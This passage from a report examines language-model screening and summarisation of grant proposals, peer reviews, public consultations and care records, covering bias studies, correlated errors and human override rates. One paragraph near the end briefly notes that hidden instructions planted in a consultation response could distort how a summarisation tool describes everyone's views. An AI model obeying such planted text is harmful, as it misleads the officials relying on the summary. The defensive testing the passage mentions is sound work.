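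One weakness is that the two lists of universities differ in more than prestige. Four of the eight low-ranked universities are in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, and the invented authors' names matched those countries. In one review, Gemini wrote that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", which could be a reaction to the university, the country or both.

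### How large the effect is

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, kept country and state constant by pairing Harvard with Bridgewater State University, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. GPT-4o mini judged ten papers from the journal *PNAS* under 40 invented names, first as an editor and then as a specialist reviewer. It produced about 400,000 responses.

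Affiliation with a less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised the share of reviews that recommended rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, which was only just statistically significant, and had no clear effect on desk rejection. Gender and race by themselves changed scores by 0.3% at most. However, the gap between women and men in rejection recommendations was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

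How much a 1% difference matters depends on how tightly the model's scores are bunched. Gemma's scores in the UKRI study fell in such a narrow range that a 1% penalty would be about a fifth of a standard deviation. A screen that holds back the lower half would then lose about 31% of the best proposals from less prestigious universities, instead of the 24% estimated earlier. This example combines one model's penalty with another's spread of scores, so it shows only that a small bias can matter. Published *PNAS* papers are also far from the rejection threshold, and Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on weaker manuscripts.

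Two other studies found no such bias. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open-weight models review 165 ICLR 2026 papers and concluded that the authors' institutions made no difference. Yet both models gave higher average scores to prestigious institutions than to obscure ones, 7.44 against 7.38 and 7.13 against 7.08. These gaps of 0.7% to 0.8% are close to what Howell and colleagues found with far more responses, so Alharbi and Howell disagree more about whether the effect is real than about its size. The obscure institutions were also fictitious, so the models could not have learned their reputations.

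Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, asked five open-weight models to guess which of four quality tiers the journal that published each of 200 papers belonged to. Affiliation had no significant effect, but this is a weak test of prejudice against obscure universities. The models were right at most 35% of the time, when random guessing would give 25%, and the "low-tier" affiliation was the Walter Reed Army Institute, a well-known medical research centre.

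Current models still react to names, though unpredictably. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the writing in four documents, and changed only the filename. On average, Gemini marked a file "from Chen" just 0.05 points out of 10 below the same file "from Sergey", but it marked Chen 0.24 higher on an exam answer and 0.35 lower on a book excerpt. Four documents by one author can't show how common such differences are, but an institution that checked only the average would conclude that its screen treats the two names almost equally.

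Human reviewers are not neutral either. Popov describes an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which reviewers rated a paper's novelty, relevance and clarity higher when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. Shen and colleagues cite a test of GPT-3.5 in which prestigious affiliations raised acceptance by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points in an earlier study of people. The comparison is rough because the people and the model judged different abstracts, but it suggests that replacing a human reviewer who sees names with a model that also sees them could reduce prestige bias.

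Identity can also have the opposite effect. In AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), *Need or Reputation?*, five models played a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, mostly those from poorer countries, while two small open-weight models favoured people from the Global North. When the models handled requests one at a time, they approved them all. As with dialect, comparing people side by side may have brought out the preference.

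### What hiding names can do

Howell and colleagues recommend removing names and affiliations from the text before the model receives it. They point out that this is easier to enforce for a model than for people, because the model receives only what the software gives it. They also consider it more reliable than telling the model to be fair, since studies they review found that such instructions have superficial or unstable effects.

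An institution that hides names would have to hide them for everyone. In one experiment, the rate of rejection recommendations was 1.7 percentage points higher for papers without any author information than for papers with it, so a screen that hid only some applicants' names would put those applicants at a disadvantage.

Removing the author line may not hide the author. GPT-4o mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers from text without names, because preprints or press coverage had entered its training data, and the researchers had to alter titles and abstracts to prevent this. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) reports that models can often narrow down who wrote a new paper from its title and abstract, and do so better than people. The models had only five candidates to choose from, which is much easier than naming one researcher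 among thousands. Neither result shows that identifying the author would change the score a model gives. Most people who send complaints have published nothing, so a model is unlikely to recognise them, but their dialect or job may still be obvious from what they write.

Sometimes the sender's identity is evidence. A finished paper is equally good whoever wrote it, but a funder may reasonably want to know whether an applicant has run a large trial before. Rees and Wilsdon propose giving more weight to applicants' records, which would make it impossible to hide the applicants' identities. Similarly, a nurse who was on duty is better placed to report a disabled alarm than someone who heard about it later. An institution could remove the nurse's name from the complaint and keep the job title. It should also keep the names on file for the human overseer, who may need to know whether five similar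 complaints came from five people or one.

### Papers about risk, bias and failure

The second concern is that a screen may give submissions lower scores because they bring bad news. The main evidence is *LLM-REVal*, from October 2025, which simulated a conference. It used 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics, and papers that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. The models predicted the results of their experiments instead of running them. DeepSeek R1 then played three reviewers and a chair, and accepted papers with an average score of 6 or more. The system revised rejected papers based on the reviews and resubmitted them up to five times.

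In the first round, the simulated conference accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. By the third round it had accepted every model-written paper, but 5% of the human-written papers were rejected every time. The researchers noticed that low-scoring human-written papers often dealt with bias, risks, attacks or limitations. They counted negative keywords in the abstracts and found that human-written papers with more of them scored lower, a pattern they call an aversion to critical statements.

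The evidence for that is thin. It is a correlation within 100 papers, and nobody rewrote a paper to be more or less critical while keeping the rest the same. The keyword list includes "risk", "injustice" and "harmful", but also "gap", "drop", "sparsity" and "challenging", which appear in many technical papers that criticise nobody. In the model-written papers the relation was reversed, and more negative keywords went with higher scores. A penalty for the words themselves can't explain both patterns. Perhaps the model-written papers mention problems mainly to announce solutions, and the reviewing model gives higher scores for that.

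The comparison with human judgement is also weaker than it seems, because the simulated reviewers scored the repeatedly rejected papers no lower than people had. Real ICLR reviewers had given the papers about 5 out of 10, and the simulated reviewers' average scores for successive versions ranged from about 5.5 to 5.7. The researchers take the human scores, and the conference's acceptance of one of the papers, as a sign that experts valued them. The papers failed in the simulation because they stayed below a threshold of 6, and most of them may have failed with people too.

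### From critical papers to objections

*LLM-REVal* didn't test complaints or objections, and its result applies poorly to them. A paper about bias in language models describes a problem in the world, while someone who objects is telling the reader that the reader's own plan or conduct is wrong. If a model scored all criticism lower, this might hardly affect a complaints office, because every complaint's score would drop by about the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. The danger is a penalty that grows with the seriousness of the accusation, or that applies when the accused is the overseer or the model itself.

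A public consultation is more vulnerable to a scoring penalty on criticism, because supporters and opponents compete for attention. Suppose 500 people support a plan and 500 object to it, with equally good arguments, and an official reads only the 200 highest-ranked responses. If criticism lowers a response's score by half a standard deviation, the official will read about 134 supportive responses and 66 critical ones, and may reasonably conclude that the public favours the plan by two to one. No study cited here has measured such a penalty.

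Other research on peer review gives some reason for concern. According to the literature review in *LLM-REVal*, Ye and colleagues found that model reviewers give too much weight to limitations that authors disclose, and Tyser and colleagues found them insensitive to ethical concerns. The first finding could apply to a complainant who admits to not having seen everything, and the second to someone who objects that a legal and efficient plan is unfair. A direct test would keep a complaint's facts and tone constant and change only its target, for example from an outside supplier to the office that runs the screen.

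### When every institution uses a similar model

An applicant who meets a prejudiced editor can send the paper elsewhere, but that works only if the next reader makes different mistakes. Suppose 100 people with good proposals each apply to two funders, and each funder's screen wrongly holds back 20 of them.

| | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Held back by both | 4 | 20 |
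| Held back by one | 32 | 0 |
| Let through by both | 64 | 80 |

In both columns, each funder has a recall of 80% and the screens make 40 wrong rejections in total, but 96 people reach at least one expert in the first column and only 80 do in the second. No funder could detect this difference from its own records. With five funders, independent screens would all reject about one good applicant in 3,000, while identical screens would still all reject one in five.

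Real screens fall between these extremes. If each screen misses a share m of good submissions, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then

Share missed by both = m² + φ × m × (1 − m).

With m = 0.2 and φ = 0.5, that is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. The same formula applies to a single funder that uses a second model to check the first one's rejections. An independent second model would recover 16 of the 20 lost proposals, but one with φ = 0.5 would recover only eight.

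Sandström and Thelwall's study of Swedish applications allows a rough estimate of how much different models' errors correlate. The models' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.22 on average and with one another at 0.34. If agreement with the experts were all the models had in common, they would correlate with one another at only 0.22², or 0.05. Taking the experts' scores as the truth, the models' errors therefore correlate at about (0.34 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.31. If scores follow a bell curve, two such screens that each miss 20% would both miss about 7%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent and 20% if they were identical. Two funders using the same model with similar instructions would come much closer to 20%.

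*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports large correlations in how models err, and warns that employers could systematically screen out the same applicants. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) measured this in hiring. They gave ten open-weight models a job advertisement and two invented candidates in each of 76 occupations, and varied the race, gender and age that one candidate's profile implied. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as intended.

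All ten models rejected the same candidate in 5.6% of cases before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. If they chose at random, this would happen in about 0.1% of cases. Much of this agreement may be justified, because post-training also made the models better at matching candidates' skills to the job. But the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups with the same qualifications, which shows bias. Age was the main cause of these differences. Post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older candidates, and eight of the ten shifted in that direction.

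Discrimination by human employers is less uniform. Bone and colleagues cite a large experiment by Kline and colleagues in which employers contacted Black applicants 2.1% less often than white ones on average, but differed greatly from one another, so a rejected applicant had a better chance elsewhere. Some model biases also vary. In *Justice in Judgment*, some models favoured men and others women, so an author who lost points with one model might gain them with another. But all nine models favoured the highly ranked universities, so an author from Lagos would gain little by seeking a funder that used a different model.

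## Summaries that stand between people and decision-makers

If a ministry uses a language model to summarise a public consultation and its officials read only a list of themes with a number beside each, an objection missing from the list is little more likely to reach them than one that a filter held back. The ministry can still truthfully say that it analysed every response. The person who raised the objection gets no rejection email and has no reason to suspect a problem.

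### How a decisive objection disappears

Suppose a ministry plans to make landlords register their properties and to fine those who register late. It receives 10,000 responses. Three people who don't know one another say that the law behind the scheme lets the minister charge fees but not impose fines. If they are right, a court could strike down the fines.

| Step | What the tool does | What happens to the three objections |
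|---|---|---|
| Extract | Notes the points in each response | It notes "the minister has no power to impose fines" |
| Merge | Combines similar points into a short list of themes | The point joins "concerns about fines", along with complaints that the fines are too high |
| Assign | Labels each response with themes from the list | All three get the label "concerns about fines" |
| Count | Adds up the responses under each theme | They join 1,900 other responses under that label |

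Officials read that 19% of respondents have concerns about fines and halve the fine, but the smaller fine is just as unlawful. Every label was correct, so an official who checked the labels would find no errors.

Having three people make the legal point helps only in the first step, extraction. If the model notes the point in 80% of the responses that make it, and its misses are independent, at least one of the three gets through 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³). But merging is a single decision that affects all three. Even if the point becomes its own theme, its count is three, or 0.03%, which puts it at the bottom of the list.

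Published lists of themes are often short. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, summarised 361 written answers to one question as five themes, from nationalisation (19%) to regulation and accountability (9%). A theme that appeared in 8% of the answers would have been left out.

Counts help a ministry learn what respondents care about, though campaigns can inflate them. About 96% of the commission's 50,114 responses came through four campaigns. But the number of people who notice a legal defect doesn't affect whether it is real. In the United States, federal agencies must respond to significant comments on proposed regulations, and they can't identify those comments by counting themes. A court can set a regulation aside if the agency ignored a significant comment.

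### The UK government's Consult tool

The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult first generates themes from all the responses to a question. Officials edit, merge or split the themes and approve a final list. A language model then assigns each response to one or more themes, and a dashboard shows the count for each theme.

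Makinson, Lowe and colleagues reported the first live test, on Scottish plans to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures, in *Consult Evaluation* (2025). A separate *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, covers a consultation on health and disability benefits, for which 125 people checked 87,738 answers. Figures for the water review come from a UK government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

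All three use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response and Consult assigns only A, Consult's precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.67.

| | Cosmetic procedures | Water | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult's themes left unchanged | 60% | not given | 73% |
| F1, Consult and reviewers | 0.76 | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.82 |
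| F1, reviewers with one another | 0.81 (from an earlier consultation) | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Median time to check an answer | 23 seconds | not given | 19 seconds |

Sorting the water responses took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The checking averaged about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. The government hopes the tool will eventually save 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an archived government page, reports that initial tests suggested the tool would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods.

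When reviewers corrected Consult, they mostly added themes it had missed. They added 1,671 and removed 763 in the Scottish test, and added 19,047 and removed 6,498 in the main benefits test. These corrections had little effect on most rankings. In the Scottish test, themes typically moved about one place, but in four of the six questions a single theme moved four or five places.

### Is Consult more consistent than people?

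The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's labels were closer to reviewers' labels than reviewers' labels were to each other. The study's design makes this result likely even if the reviewers are good, because they edited Consult's labels instead of labeling answers from scratch. If two reviewers each change the labels on 27% of answers independently, both leave Consult's labels unchanged on only 53% of answers (0.73 × 0.73), so they will tend to differ from each other more than either differs from Consult.

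The two scores also come from different phases of the test, and officials revised the themes in between, which could have a large effect. On answers from a campaign website, Consult's F1 score rose from between 0.42 and 0.46 in the first phase, slightly below the reviewers' 0.48 with one another, to 0.86 in the second. The water figures have a different flaw, because they give Consult two chances to match the experts. The government reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

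A fairer test keeps the tool's labels hidden from the people who label the responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes both kinds of test for a similar tool, which uses Google's Gemini models. The F1 score was 0.93 when reviewers edited the tool's labels and 0.75 when people worked without seeing them. The two tests used different responses, so seeing the tool's labels may explain only part of the gap.

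Even so, the tool did about as well as people. On nearly 8,600 answers, almost all labelled blind, its agreement with individual human coders was 0.56, compared with 0.52 between the coders themselves. On this scale, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is good evidence that such tools can count common themes about as reliably as people do.

### Why these scores say little about rare points

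If a tool mislabelled all three legal objections in the landlord consultation, its share of correctly labelled responses would fall by only 0.03 percentage points. The benefits evaluation excluded themes with under 5% of answers from its ranking test, because small changes in a low count can move a theme many places. That is reasonable for a test of rankings, but in a consultation with 10,000 responses the same cutoff would exclude a point that 499 people made.

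A tool also needs a way to show that a response doesn't fit the list. Consult had an "Other" option in the Scottish test but assigned it only 47 times, while reviewers assigned it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", so Consult had recorded people as giving no reason when the reviewers thought they had given one.

Not all of these were new points. Reviewers sometimes used "Other" for generally negative responses, or because they had overlooked a suitable theme. They later thought that most of the missing points had been on Consult's original, longer list, so some were lost when people shortened it.

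In the benefits test, the reviewers could choose "None of the above", but Consult could not. The reviewers chose it for 4.5% of answers, or about 3,200. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes this as a sign that the list included every common theme. But those answers could easily include a rare and important objection, and Consult had no way to set them aside.

Officials also cannot rely on the model to flag labels that may be wrong. The Department for Transport hoped to use the probabilities its model gave to its labels as a measure of doubt. The model gave probabilities close to 100% for every label tested, including those that reviewers thought were wrong.

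These evaluations date from 2025, and newer models probably assign themes more accurately. But the objection in the landlord example would still be lost, because the tool assigned the correct theme and that theme was too broad.

### Do summaries keep minority views?

Some tools write a summary in prose instead of counting themes. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarizing opinions that Americans wrote about public questions. Other participants rated how well some of the summaries represented their own views. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion.

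One study collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than the rest. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. By comparison, the best and worst models' overall scores differed by 0.07.

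The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as one that linked tariffs to public discussion of race. Most models represented these opinions less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the minority's small size doesn't explain the result.

The two methods picked out largely different people. Those who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly, using phrases such as "I'm not sure", even when their views were common. Their lower scores may therefore be another case of models giving less weight to hedged writing.

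The scoring model is a weakness of the study, because its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48. It may give low scores to hesitant or unusual opinions regardless of what the summary contains. Some gap is unavoidable, since a short summary gives more space to views that many people share. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that models should nevertheless represent minority views faithfully while drawing out what the majority thinks. An average score can't show whether they do, because a gap of 0.03 could result from giving every unusual opinion slightly less space or from leaving out a few entirely.

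### The same care needs, for a man and a woman

A summary of one person's file can also leave out important information. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used social workers' descriptions of 617 older people who received care from a London council. Rickman made a copy of each description with only the person's gender swapped, then had four models summarise both versions at six length limits. The table shows how many health-related terms appeared in the summaries.

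| Model | Physical health: women | Physical health: men | Mental health: women | Mental health: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google, 2024) | 14,391 | 15,065 | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | 13,696 | 13,618 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| BART (Meta, 2019) | 6,735 | 6,734 | 1,608 | 1,704 |
| T5 (Google, 2019) | 5,568 | 5,640 | 1,426 | 1,379 |

Only Gemma's differences were statistically significant. Gemma also described men's needs more directly, using "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 were about men. In one pair of summaries, the man was described as having "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", and the woman as having "subsequent health complications". In another, the man was described as having a complex medical history, and the woman as living alone in a town house.

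Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Of the two older models, BART used "emotional" more often for women, and T5 described men as happy more often than women. In one case, BART said that a woman continued to make unwise decisions about her care but left this out of the man's summary.

Gemma's summaries of women rarely contained false statements. In about 1.6 million checks across all four models, Rickman found only 18 cases of a medical term that wasn't in the original. The main problem was omission, which a care manager can't detect by reading the summary.

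The average difference was small, about one physical-health term for every five or six summaries, and the study didn't measure whether women would receive less care. An in-person assessment would correct some false impressions, though Rickman doubts it would correct them all. The models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, and the texts had at most 500 words. Still, Gemma and Llama 3 were similar in size and came out in the same year, so a council can't assume its model is fair because a comparable one was.

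### What officials read before

Without a summary, decision-makers often read only part of the material. Care records can span decades, and Rickman notes that people have come to avoidable harm because staff didn't know what their records contained. In consultations, analysts usually build a list of themes from a small sample. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends sampling 100 to 200 responses. If three people out of 10,000 report a legal defect, a random sample of 200 has only a 6% chance of including any of them. For very large consultations, some departments never analyse the remaining responses.

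People who label responses also disagree. In an earlier test of Consult, two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of responses. A tool that processes every response about as consistently as people do is a clear improvement on a team that reads one in ten.

The comparison is less favourable where a team used to read everything. Someone who reads "the minister has no power to do this" may tell a colleague, even if the list has no theme for it. In the Scottish test, reviewers still checked every response, but they hoped to check only some in future. The Department for Transport already treats checks on individual labels as optional. *Consult*, the science and technology department's transparency record, describes how teams could start drafting their report sooner from the tool's first results. If they do, the draft may be mostly written before anyone reads an unusual response.

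Officials could use some of the time the tool saves them to read submissions carefully. The water commission's experts individually read the long submissions that companies, regulators and campaign groups sent by email or post. That protects organisations with lawyers and policy staff. A retired engineer who noticed the same defect as one of these organisations, but reported it through the online form, would depend on the tool.

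### Keeping rare points in view

The simplest safeguard is to link each theme to the responses behind it. According to the UK government, officials will always review Consult's themes and can search the responses through its dashboard. Scottish reviewers at first saw three representative responses per theme, then asked for more and got ten. But representative responses are unlikely to include an unusual objection. In the landlord example, officials would be more likely to find one among the responses that fit "concerns about fines" least well.

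Officials can also prevent bad merges. The Scottish reviewers split a theme covering all "protected characteristics", such as age and disability, into a separate theme for each characteristic because they needed the detail. A practical rule would be to merge two points only if the same change to the plan would answer both. Lowering the fines would answer the complaint that they are too high, but not the complaint that they are illegal.

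Neither step recovers a point that the tool never extracted, so rare points need a separate search. The Department for Transport's tool also looks for "golden insights", which only a few people raise but which could matter for policy. Its live consultations produced 749 of them after officials' review. The department reports that the tool found 90% of the golden insights on the final lists, but this probably overstates its recall, because officials looked for missing ones in a random sample of responses. The department's method recommends reading 120 responses in one example. A sample that size would have less than a 4% chance of including any of the three legal objections among 10,000 responses, and officials would have to read about 6,300 for a 95% chance. The 90% therefore mostly reflects how many of the tool's own suggestions officials kept. A ministry could learn more by adding a few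 invented objections to an old consultation and checking whether the tool finds them.

A more targeted search would check every response, before any are merged, for a claim that the plan is unlawful, dangerous or based on a factual error. If the model flagged 2% of 10,000 responses, an official could read all 200 in under three and a half hours, at a minute each. The tool should also be able to mark a response as "none of the above", and someone should read those responses too.

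Summaries also need protection from manipulation. Hidden instructions in a response might get that one response past a filter, but they could change how a summarization tool describes everyone else's views. The Department for Transport is testing its tool against such attacks.

Software could compare each summary of a care record, and perhaps of an incident report, with its source and list what is missing. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms to find diagnoses that the models had invented. The same method could find terms that appear in the source but not in the summary, which would show a care manager that a woman's "health complications" included delirium.

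## Human checks, notice and appeal

A person who reads the submissions a filter proposes to reject can rescue the good ones. How many they rescue depends on how carefully they read and how freely they disagree with the model. These readers also make mistakes, so people who are turned down need to know that a model was involved and have a way to object.

### Three models and two readers at "la Caixa"

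The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona has used a model alongside human readers for several years to screen biomedical research proposals. Its programme awards up to €500,000 to a single research organisation and up to €1 million to a consortium, and about one applicant in 20 succeeds. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), who work for the foundation and its contractors, describe the screening in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*.

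The screen uses three language models that specialise in biomedical text. They learned from the full texts of past proposals and the scores, from 1 to 8, that peer reviewers had given those proposals. Unlike a chatbot, they receive no instructions or criteria. Each model sorts a new proposal into one of three classes. In 2023 the bottom class covered scores below 5.54 and the top class covered scores above 6.19. The screen flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class.

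Two people who have served on earlier selection committees then look at each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, it goes to peer review with the rest. Both rules favour the applicant. In a 2022 trial with 546 proposals, 216 were put in the bottom class by at least one model, but only 116 by all three.

Newman-Griffis and colleagues warn that models that learn from past successes may penalise original ideas. The foundation tells its readers about this risk and expects them to recognise a good proposal that looks unlike earlier winners. A removed proposal never gets a peer-review score, but the foundation expects to count it as a bottom-class example when it retrains the models. If the readers wrongly confirm a removal, the models may therefore learn to flag similar proposals in later rounds.

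### What happened to the flagged proposals

In the 2022 trial, the foundation ran the screen alongside its normal process and still sent every proposal to peer review. It began using the screen to remove proposals in 2023. For the 2025 round, Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, quoting *Nature*'s report, says that the models flagged 122 proposals and the readers restored 46. CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call*, which gives the foundation's own figures, confirms that 76 were removed and that 34 of the remaining 638 won funding. The 2026 edition gives the number of proposals removed but not the number flagged.

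| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Restored | Removed | Share of flags overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 | 26% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 36% |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 38% |
| 2026 | 800 | not given | not given | 78 | not given |

Only the trial shows how the removed proposals would have fared. One of the 86 won funding through the normal process. If about 5% of applicants succeeded that year, removing 86 proposals at random would have lost about four winners. The screen therefore seems to have done better than chance, although a single loss is too little to estimate its error rate precisely. It would have spared peer reviewers 85 unsuccessful proposals but lost one winner, which is worthwhile unless losing a winner is more than 85 times as bad as reviewing a proposal that fails.

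Speaking for the foundation, Bouzón-Arnáiz told *Nature*, "We are taking away proposals that have no chance of being finally selected." The trial shows that this claim is slightly overstated.

The human check did less good than the number of restored proposals suggests. In the trial, none of the 30 proposals that readers restored to peer review reached the interview stage, and both readers had agreed to drop the flagged proposal that won funding. In 2023, one of the 35 restored proposals reached an interview, but it wasn't funded. About 80 proposals reach interviews each year, so if the 65 restored proposals had been of average quality, around 11 of them would have reached interviews.

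Most of the models' flags were evidently justified. The proposals that only one or two models flagged are further evidence, because they all went to peer review without any reader choosing among them first. In 2023 only one of these proposals reached an interview, and it did not win either.

Winning is a noisy measure of quality in this programme, though. In 2020, shortlisted proposals moved an average of 3.79 places, in lists of 12, between the peer reviewers' ranking and the interview panel's. Random shuffling would have moved them 3.97 places on average, so the two rankings of shortlisted proposals were almost unrelated. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues take this movement as a sign that interviews matter. Whether a proposal reached an interview is probably a fairer test of the screen than whether it won.

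### What a 38% override rate means

An override is a human decision that reverses what the screen proposed. The 38% rate in 2025 shows that the readers weren't approving every flag automatically. It doesn't mean that each of them disagreed with the models 38% of the time, because one doubt was enough to restore a proposal. If each reader independently doubts a share q of the flags, then

Share restored = 1 − (1 − q)².

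One reader's objection was enough to restore a proposal, so if the two readers doubted the models independently, an override rate of 38% means each objected to about 21% of the flags and agreed with nearly four in five. If they tended to doubt the same proposals, each reader's rate of objection would be higher. If the foundation had required both readers to object, the same independent doubts would have restored only about 4% (0.21²) of the flagged proposals. An override rate depends on the voting rule as well as on the readers and the model, so institutions with different rules can't compare their rates directly.

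The override rate also doesn't show whether the readers restored the right proposals. If four of the 122 flagged proposals deserved funding, excellent readers might restore all four among their 46, while readers who chose 46 at random would restore one or two. Both groups would have the same override rate. A low rate could come from an accurate model or from readers who don't look closely. The foundation can follow the restored proposals through peer review, but to find out what the readers missed, it would also have to send some of the removed proposals to peer review.

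The time saved is modest. Each proposal gets at least three peer reviews, so removing 76 spared the experts at least 228 reviews in 2025, about 11% of the total. In exchange, the readers made 244 quicker checks. Several readers in the trial doubted that this was worth the effort and suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the initial screening. They thought a lottery would be cheaper and fair. The foundation replied that about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review are still immature, so a lottery at that point couldn't guarantee outstanding winners.

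### Removals by gender

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recommend checking whether a screen removes a disproportionate share of women's proposals. In a rough check using the published results for the 2025 and 2026 rounds combined, 77 of 667 proposals led by women (11.5%) dropped out at this stage, compared with 75 of 837 led by men (9.0%). A difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

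The gap was larger at the next stage, where people made the decisions. Of the proposals that went to peer review, 10.8% of those led by women reached an interview, against 15.2% of those led by men. Differences in field or in the leader's seniority may explain this gap without bias, and an earlier study by the foundation found no systematic bias in its reviewers' decisions. But models that learn from reviewers' scores would learn any prejudice in them, even without seeing names. To find out whether the models or the readers caused the gap in removals, the foundation would need to publish the flags by gender too.

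### Readers who know the model's verdict

At a workshop after the trial, the readers said that knowing an algorithm had already discarded a proposal could influence them, and they discussed not being told. The foundation objected that readers who know this only have to look for a reasonable doubt, while those who don't would have to do something close to a full review. It prefers to tell readers that wrongly removing a proposal is a far worse mistake than wrongly restoring one.

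The trial suggests that their worry was reasonable. The foundation added 13 unflagged proposals to the 216 that at least one model had flagged, and told the readers it had done so. Both readers rejected the same unflagged proposal, which then won funding in the normal process. They may have judged it more harshly because most of the proposals in the set had been flagged. But its subject was also unusual for the programme, and one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

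Lane and colleagues (2024) tested how a model's recommendations influence human screeners at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ventures that tackle social problems. They had 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screen 48 entries to a health competition. Some screeners worked alone and others saw GPT-4's recommendations. Those who saw recommendations were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry. On criteria that call for personal judgement, screeners followed the model 12 percentage points more often when it also gave written reasons.

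The model's reasons mostly made it more persuasive here, although they should help a reader spot a bad recommendation. Being more persuasive helps only when the model is right, and the test by Thorne and colleagues showed that a fluent review can miss most of a proposal's flaws.

Peer review offers evidence from a larger setting, although reviewers there decided for themselves whether to use a model. Latona and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024 were written with AI assistance. When an AI-assisted review and an unaided review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time. They also matched similar papers near the acceptance threshold and found that those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted.

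Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Reviewers who use a model may already be less expert or more generous. If the effect is real, it is small for a single score but matters near a threshold. It is also the opposite of the effect at MIT Solve, so model output doesn't always make people harsher. The effect probably depends on what the model recommends and how an institution presents it.

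Thakkar and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of self-selection by running a randomised trial at ICLR 2025. They sent reviewers optional AI feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. The feedback pointed out vague comments, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Of the reviewers who received it, 27% revised their reviews, lengthening them by an average of 80 words. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative than the originals.

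Nearly three-quarters of the reviewers changed nothing, but many may have been busy rather than exercising independent judgment. The 27% who did make changes can't be used to measure how often people defer to a screen, because the model gave no verdict on the paper. The trial is better evidence for a different use of models, in which a person reads the submission and forms a view before the model comments on that person's work.

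The European Research Council, a large European Union funder, forbids its reviewers to use an AI summary to avoid reading a proposal in full, or to ask a model for any assessment of the proposal's merit (*The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, 2026). The ban applies even to a model on the reviewer's own computer, where confidentiality isn't at risk. Reviewers may still use AI to polish their language or look up background on the topic. The rule would be hard to enforce, but it addresses a weakness in human checks. If a reader sees only the model's summary of a flagged proposal, the flag and the check may rest on the same misreading.

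A funder could also have people review proposals first and use the model afterward. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using model scores to check human reviews for bias. If reviewers rejected a proposal that the model ranked highly, the funder could have another expert read it. Used only in this way, the model could get a rejected proposal reconsidered but never remove one, though the funder would save no reading time.

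### Pass, fail or refer to a person

"la Caixa" lets its models send a proposal to peer review or refer it to two readers, but never reject it on their own. MIT Solve has used a rule under which an application can pass, fail or go to a person. This saves more time because people look only at the uncertain cases, but applications that clearly fail can be rejected without anyone reading them.

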